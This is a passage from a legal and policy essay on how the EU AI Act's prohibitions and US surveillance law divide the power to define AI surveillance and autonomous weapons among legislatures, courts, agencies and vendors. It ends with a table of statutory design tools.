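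Under this system, a call centre can look up voice analysis and find examples of what the Commission considers legal, which is much clearer than a ban on "mass surveillance" would be. But much of that clarity comes from the examples rather than from Article 5, and a court could reject the examples. The Court of Justice typically takes more than a year to answer a question, so a company that relied on the Commission's biometric condition might build a business before learning that the condition was wrong.

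No regulator or court seems to have published a decision applying Article 5 by early December 2026. Fines became possible only in August 2025, and several countries were late in setting up their authorities. The lack of cases could mean that companies are obeying the bans or that nobody has checked whether they are.

### Adding to the list

The Commission reviews Article 5 every year and reports to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote. It cannot change the list of banned practices on its own. A new ban needs a new law, which the Commission proposes and Parliament and the Council must both approve. The Commission can add some uses to the separate high-risk list by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

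In July 2026, EU lawmakers added two bans to the AI Act, one on AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans were part of the "digital omnibus" on AI, a bill meant mainly to simplify the Act and postpone its high-risk rules. Both took effect on December 2, 2026, about 28 months after the Act entered into force, far quicker than Congress was with the Wiretap Act.

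The omnibus probably helped the bans pass quickly, because legislators already had a bill moving towards an August deadline. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union, Ireland supported adding a ban, but Finland warned that new prohibitions could delay the rest of the bill.

The drafters of the new bans tried to leave fewer loopholes. A vendor breaks the law if its system is intended to produce such images, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without major technical changes and the vendor has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. The regulation's preamble ties "adequate" to the state of the art, so vendors will have to do more as safeguards improve, even without another amendment. A user breaks the law only by trying to make the images.

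Some terms will still need interpretation. The ban on intimate images covers only "realistic" depictions of an identifiable person, which excludes cartoons, but stylized images could still be disputed. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines that are open for comment until January 8, 2027, so companies must again interpret the bans before final guidance exists. On the day the bans took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

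### Armies and intelligence agencies

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. A company that sells the same system to the army and the police must comply with the Act, but the Act does not apply to the army's use of the system for defence.

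Article 5 therefore does not settle the meaning of either term in the Anthropic dispute. It does not mention autonomous weapons, and it would not restrict a European army that bought a tank-hunting drone or a model that ranks targets. The Act's preamble mentions "mass surveillance" as a reason for banning the scraping of facial images, but the Act does not define the term or ban the practice by that name. An intelligence agency could use live facial recognition in a public square without breaking Article 5.

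The Court of Justice can still decide what counts as national security. It has held that the term covers terrorism and other serious threats to the state, but not road safety, and that governments cannot avoid EU law just by invoking it. The Commission says that a military or intelligence system comes under the Act when someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily. The ban would therefore apply if the agency on the square began using its system to look for pickpockets.

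The Act leaves gaps for the police too. Suppose a European police force, rather than an intelligence agency, had a language model write the 100,000 profiles from the earlier example. Writing them would probably not violate Article 5. The ban on inferring religion or political views covers only inferences from biometric data, and the guidelines specifically exclude social media activity. The ban on predicting crime would apply only if the model tried to predict crimes. The main obstacle would be data protection law, which lets the police process information about religion or politics only when strictly necessary. If the city then used the profiles to decide who gets public housing, the ban on social scoring would probably apply, because a resident's politics and friends are irrelevant to their need for housing.

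## Who should have the final word?

In the European Union, legislators wrote the list of banned AI practices and one court has the last word on it. Americans still disagree about who should have the last word. The argument is oldest in surveillance law, where it began as a contest between Congress and the courts.

### Kerr and Solove on Congress

Kerr (2004), in *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*, disputed what he called the popular view that judges should respond to new surveillance technology by reading the Fourth Amendment broadly. He criticized *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police had pointed a thermal camera at a house to look for heat from marijuana lamps. The Supreme Court held that the police needed a warrant. It also announced a rule for every sense-enhancing device "not in general public use", although it did not need that rule to decide the case.

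Kerr thought legislatures would do better than courts because they can write a whole scheme at once, with stricter rules for worse intrusions, act while a technology is new, and consult experts. Courts settle one dispute at a time, have to wait for a case, and mostly learn what the parties choose to explain. Kerr estimated that Fourth Amendment rules lag at least a decade behind technology, and he wanted courts to "place a thumb on the scale in favor of judicial caution" until a technology stabilized. In 2010, he gave a new example in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Fourth Amendment, New Technologies, and the Case for Caution*, describing the justices' trouble with pagers during an argument about a police officer's text messages.

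*Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference* (Solove, 2005) compared these claims with what Congress had done. Kerr had complained that pen registers were common by the 1960s but that the Supreme Court did not rule on them until 1979. Congress did not legislate on them until 1986. By Solove's count, Congress had made major changes to electronic surveillance law only five times, in 1934, 1968, 1978, 1986 and 2001.

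The statutes also had odd gaps. FISA regulated video surveillance but the Wiretap Act did not cover silent video, so a foreign spy had more statutory protection from a hidden camera than an American citizen did. Many privacy laws depended on who held the information, so a hospital had to protect medical details that a medical website did not. Kerr had praised Congress for creating eight different legal thresholds for surveillance, though he had also called this body of law "famously complex, if not entirely impenetrable". Solove pointed out that local police officers had to tell the thresholds apart.

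Solove used one of Kerr's own examples against him to argue that courts can learn what they need to know about technology. A trial judge had misunderstood how internet providers respond to court orders, and the appeals court reversed the judge after Kerr filed a brief explaining the process. Solove added that judges have to interpret surveillance statutes anyway, so they need to understand the technology even if Congress writes the rules.

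Kerr replied that Solove was comparing real statutes with an idealized Fourth Amendment that courts had never applied. This is a fair objection. In 1986, for instance, the Supreme Court declined to restrict highly magnified aerial photographs, and Congress then did nothing about them either. Solove's conclusion was more modest than his title, since he was not convinced that either branch had a strong advantage.

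Congress has sometimes moved quickly. In 1978 the Supreme Court allowed police to search a newspaper's offices for photographs of a demonstration, and Congress restricted such searches two years later. But newspapers knew they had been searched and could complain loudly, while people whom an agency profiles in secret don't know they have anything to complain about.

Events since 2005 have supported both sides. Courts, not Congress, extended warrant protection to stored email and phone locations, as Solove would have wanted. But courts have done little about the government's purchases of data. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book, faults him for leaving those purchases outside the Fourth Amendment and notes that agencies keep them away from courts. If judges seldom see a practice, Congress may be the only body able to restrict it. Brookings' *It's time for Congress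 to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) says more generally that the Fourth Amendment "cannot do all the work alone".

### Bills on surveillance and weapons

The best argument for giving Congress the final word is that voters elect it and its statutes bind every later administration until Congress changes them. It has not yet passed a statute defining either AI surveillance or autonomous weapons.

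The 2024 House bill on data purchases would have avoided the word "surveillance" by regulating the purchase itself, but it died in the Senate. The rules on autonomous weapons that a Senate committee approved in 2026 will not be binding unless Congress passes them.

The annual defence authorization is a natural place for such rules because Congress passes one every year. Negotiators were still working on the fiscal 2027 bill in mid-November. A yearly bill also partly eases the worry that statutes freeze definitions. If Congress wrote the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon into one year's act and the definition proved too broad, Congress could correct it the next year. But a short definition in a bill that covers the whole military may get little debate.

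### Should agencies decide?

President Trump summed up the government's case when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Department of War obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" (quoted in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026). Voters choose the President, who appoints the Secretary of War, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, also raises a practical concern about commanders depending on a vendor.

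Agencies also have expertise and speed. Pentagon officials know classified facts about weapons that few legislators or judges learn. The FCC ruled on cloned voices less than three months after asking for comments. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, notes that Chinese law requires companies to support the state's goals, while American companies can resist or set conditions. She leaves open whether this difference puts the United States at a disadvantage or reflects a deliberate choice about power.

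The argument from elections is weaker when an interpretation is secret, because voters cannot punish what they have never seen. Roosevelt's private memorandum on wiretapping and the FISA court's secret reading of "relevant" both escaped voters' control for years. An agency also has less claim to interpret a rule meant to restrain the agency itself. The FCC had no obvious reason to want a narrow definition of "artificial voice", since the ban applied to other people's calls, whereas an intelligence agency that defines "surveillance" is deciding how much of its own work needs permission.

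One answer is to create disagreement inside the agency. In *Electronic Surveillance Law and the Intra-Agency Separation of Powers*, Ohm drew on his years as a lawyer in the Justice Department's computer crime section to divide surveillance techniques into three groups: those with settled rules, those that courts are now arguing about, and "Bleeding Edge" techniques that people outside law enforcement often do not know about. Courts cannot review these last techniques until police use them to gather evidence and prosecutors charge someone. Until then, the department's lawyers settle most of the ambiguities themselves.

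Ohm's estimate suggests that judges review only a small share of the wiretapping of computer networks. Investigators sought fewer than ten court orders a year for it, and only four in 2011, but he believed from experience that it happened at least ten times as often, mostly under exceptions that require no order.

He reasoned that a judge restrains police because the judge knows the facts, has different interests from the investigators, and has the power to refuse or delay. Officials could also meet these conditions. Two offices in the department's Criminal Division already understood electronic surveillance, but managers seemed to assign each new question to one or the other, and he found no court brief signed by lawyers from both. He wanted the two offices to debate new techniques before the department adopted a position.

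This proposal needs no new statute, and it could work on secret programmes that no court will see. But both offices answer to the same Attorney General, who can overrule them, and Ohm admitted that his evidence about the division of work was thin. The senior review in the Pentagon's weapons directive is a similar check, but it applies only after someone has classified the weapon as autonomous, which is too late to help with the definition.

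### Should courts decide?

Federal judges do not have to defend a surveillance programme or win an election. They must normally explain their rulings in public and can protect people who have no influence in Congress. Their independence matters most when the government is interpreting a limit on its own power.

But courts often rule late. The *Chatrie* decision came seven years after the search, by which time the technique no longer worked on Google. Secrecy keeps many other practices from reaching a judge at all.

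Limited technical knowledge seems a smaller problem, as long as someone from each side explains the technology. A judge deciding whether a model "identified" the owners of 100,000 phones could learn from experts in a few days how the matching works. She would have more trouble if she heard only from the agency, as the FISA court did before it approved bulk collection.

Giving judges a say over everything would also slow down ordinary police work. Ohm supported a larger role for courts but accepted that investigations start with hunches, and that an officer should not need a judge's permission to use a search engine or read a public website. This exception becomes much larger if an officer can ask a model to read every public post in a city, rather than reading a few pages personally.

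Kerr later proposed a way to use judges without asking them to design the rules. According to an abstract on the privacy website PogoWasRight, he argued that Congress should adopt a rule of lenity for national security surveillance, like the one in criminal law. Judges would narrowly read any statute that did not clearly give the government a power, and the government would have to ask Congress for more. Under this rule, the FISA court might well have refused to stretch the pen register provisions to cover bulk internet data in 2004, and the administration would then have had to make its case to Congress.

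The proposal gives the job of seeking new legislation to intelligence agencies, which are best able to do it because they know what they want and have regular access to congressional committees. However, a useful and fairly harmless technique could wait years for approval. The proposal also doesn't restrain an agency that never asks a court.

### Should vendors decide?

The Internet Governance Project argues that private companies should have a larger role in governing AI because they know their own systems best and are often the first to notice the risks. This knowledge matters most in judging whether a model works. Anthropic's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare rested on experience the Pentagon may not have had.

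A vendor can also set a limit where no person would apply one. CEPA expects the human role in targeting to shrink "from judgment to oversight, and from oversight to exception handling". If an officer approves 360 targets an hour, a model that is built not to rank certain targets may be a better safeguard than the officer.

Vendors also have the ordinary freedom to refuse a sale. In their brief to the D.C. Circuit, TechNet and three other trade associations warned that companies will reconsider selling to the government if it can turn a contract dispute into a finding of national security risk. The court upheld the designation anyway, so refusal now carries a risk that most vendors had probably never considered.

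Vendors have no public mandate, though, and their expertise covers only part of the question. A company may know better than anyone how often its model mistakes a bus for a tank, but it has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up for security. As models improve, the reliability argument also weakens, while the objection to mass surveillance grows stronger. A vendor that makes both arguments, as Anthropic did, is drawing on its engineering expertise only when it discusses reliability. It objects to surveillance as a concerned citizen would.

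The more serious problem is that a refusal may change little. The Internet Governance Project points out that a competitor willing to accommodate the government can undercut a company that refuses. OpenAI signed its agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. If five vendors can do the work and four refuse, the department can buy from the fifth, so the most permissive vendor effectively sets the limit.

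Replacing a vendor is harder in practice than in theory. The military used Claude in an attack on Iran the day after the President ordered agencies to stop using it, according to the Internet Governance Project. A vendor whose product is deeply integrated into classified systems has some bargaining power for months. But that power comes from the difficulty of switching, which has nothing to do with whether the vendor's limits are wise.

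The group proposes that the law shield companies from retaliation for keeping meaningful safety standards. Legislators would then have to decide which standards deserve protection, and so address some of the questions about surveillance and weapons that they have avoided so far.

### Tools for dividing the decision

Lawmakers can write a statute so that different people decide at different times, rather than giving the whole decision to one body. Each way of dividing the decision prevents one kind of failure but allows another.

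| Tool | Failure it would prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-neutral terms | A new technology falls outside the law, as computer data did after 1968 | Whoever applies the terms gains power over them |
| Technology-specific terms | Officials stretch an old rule to a technology that lawmakers never discussed | Gaps until lawmakers act again |
| Expiry dates | A law outlives the facts that justified it | Lapses and last-minute bargaining |
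| Delegated definitions with public reasons | A definition stays out of date for decades | The agency may write the definition to suit itself |
| Published interpretations | Officials rely on a reading that nobody else can challenge | Adversaries may learn about the government's methods |
| Advance rulings | People act on a guess and learn years later that it was wrong | The applicant chooses which facts to present |

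Most recent proposals, including Cooper's plan for ECPA, favour technology-neutral terms. Such terms also have a political advantage, because people who disagree about details can still agree on a broad phrase. Crootof and Ard cite "meaningful human control" over weapons, which many states might accept while disagreeing widely about what it requires. The disagreement returns when someone has to apply the phrase to a particular drone.

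Crootof and Ard describe the main opposing argument, which Paul Ohm made. A technology-specific surveillance law stops applying when a new technology replaces the old one. A law about telephones, for example, does not govern the internet. Ohm considered this an unappreciated benefit, because lawmakers must then debate the new technology instead of letting officials extend an old compromise to it. Such a law expires when the technology changes rather than on a fixed date, so the new debate happens when it is most useful.

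Whether Ohm's argument works seems to depend on whether the law grants a power or protects people. If a government power does not cover a new technology, the government will notice and ask Congress to extend it. Congress amended the pen register law within weeks of the September 11 attacks. But when a legal protection has the same gap, the people affected may never find out. This suggests writing powers in specific terms and prohibitions in technology-neutral ones. However, many surveillance laws both grant powers and protect people. The pen register law requires police to get an order but makes it very easy to get, so extending the law to email added both a safeguard and a power.

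Specific rules can also outlast their purpose. Crootof and Ard mention elevator regulations that require buildings to have or make room for elevator operators. Some are still in force, even though buttons made the job unnecessary.

Expiry dates force a decision even when nobody notices that the technology has changed. Section 702 shows their drawbacks, since it lapsed in a dispute over an appointment and the surveillance continued anyway. Expiry dates also work only if legislators know what they are renewing, and many did not when they renewed Section 215. An expiry date combined with a secret interpretation may be worse than no expiry date, because the government can cite the renewal as approval of that interpretation.

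Publishing interpretations would fix that problem and need not reveal much about operations. The published opinions on the company that resisted Section 702 left out its name and what it did, but the public could still see how the judges had read the law. A similar rule could require the Pentagon to publish how it distinguishes a "specific target group" from a general class of targets, without identifying any weapon.

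When a law lets an agency define prohibited uses, the agency's procedure matters as much as its power. Copyright law bans breaking digital locks, but every three years officials hear requests for exemptions, and by 2021 they had granted them for fourteen classes of works, according to Crootof and Ard. A law on AI surveillance could require an agency to explain publicly, on a similar schedule, which new techniques the law covers. But many scholars think the copyright process serves the public poorly, and people are even less likely to attend a hearing about a surveillance technique they have never heard of.

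An advance ruling would let a vendor or agency describe a planned use and get an official answer before starting. Before buying any data, an intelligence agency could ask whether writing the 100,000 profiles counts as surveillance, rather than leaving the question to a lawsuit that may never come. But the people in the profiles would not be there to dispute the agency's description, so someone would have to argue for them.

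Such rulings can also change after people have relied on them, as ATF's rulings on bump stocks did. With AI, the product may change before the official revises the ruling. A ruling that a model only suggests targets might be right for the version the Army tested but wrong for the next one, so the ruling would need to specify which changes require a new application.
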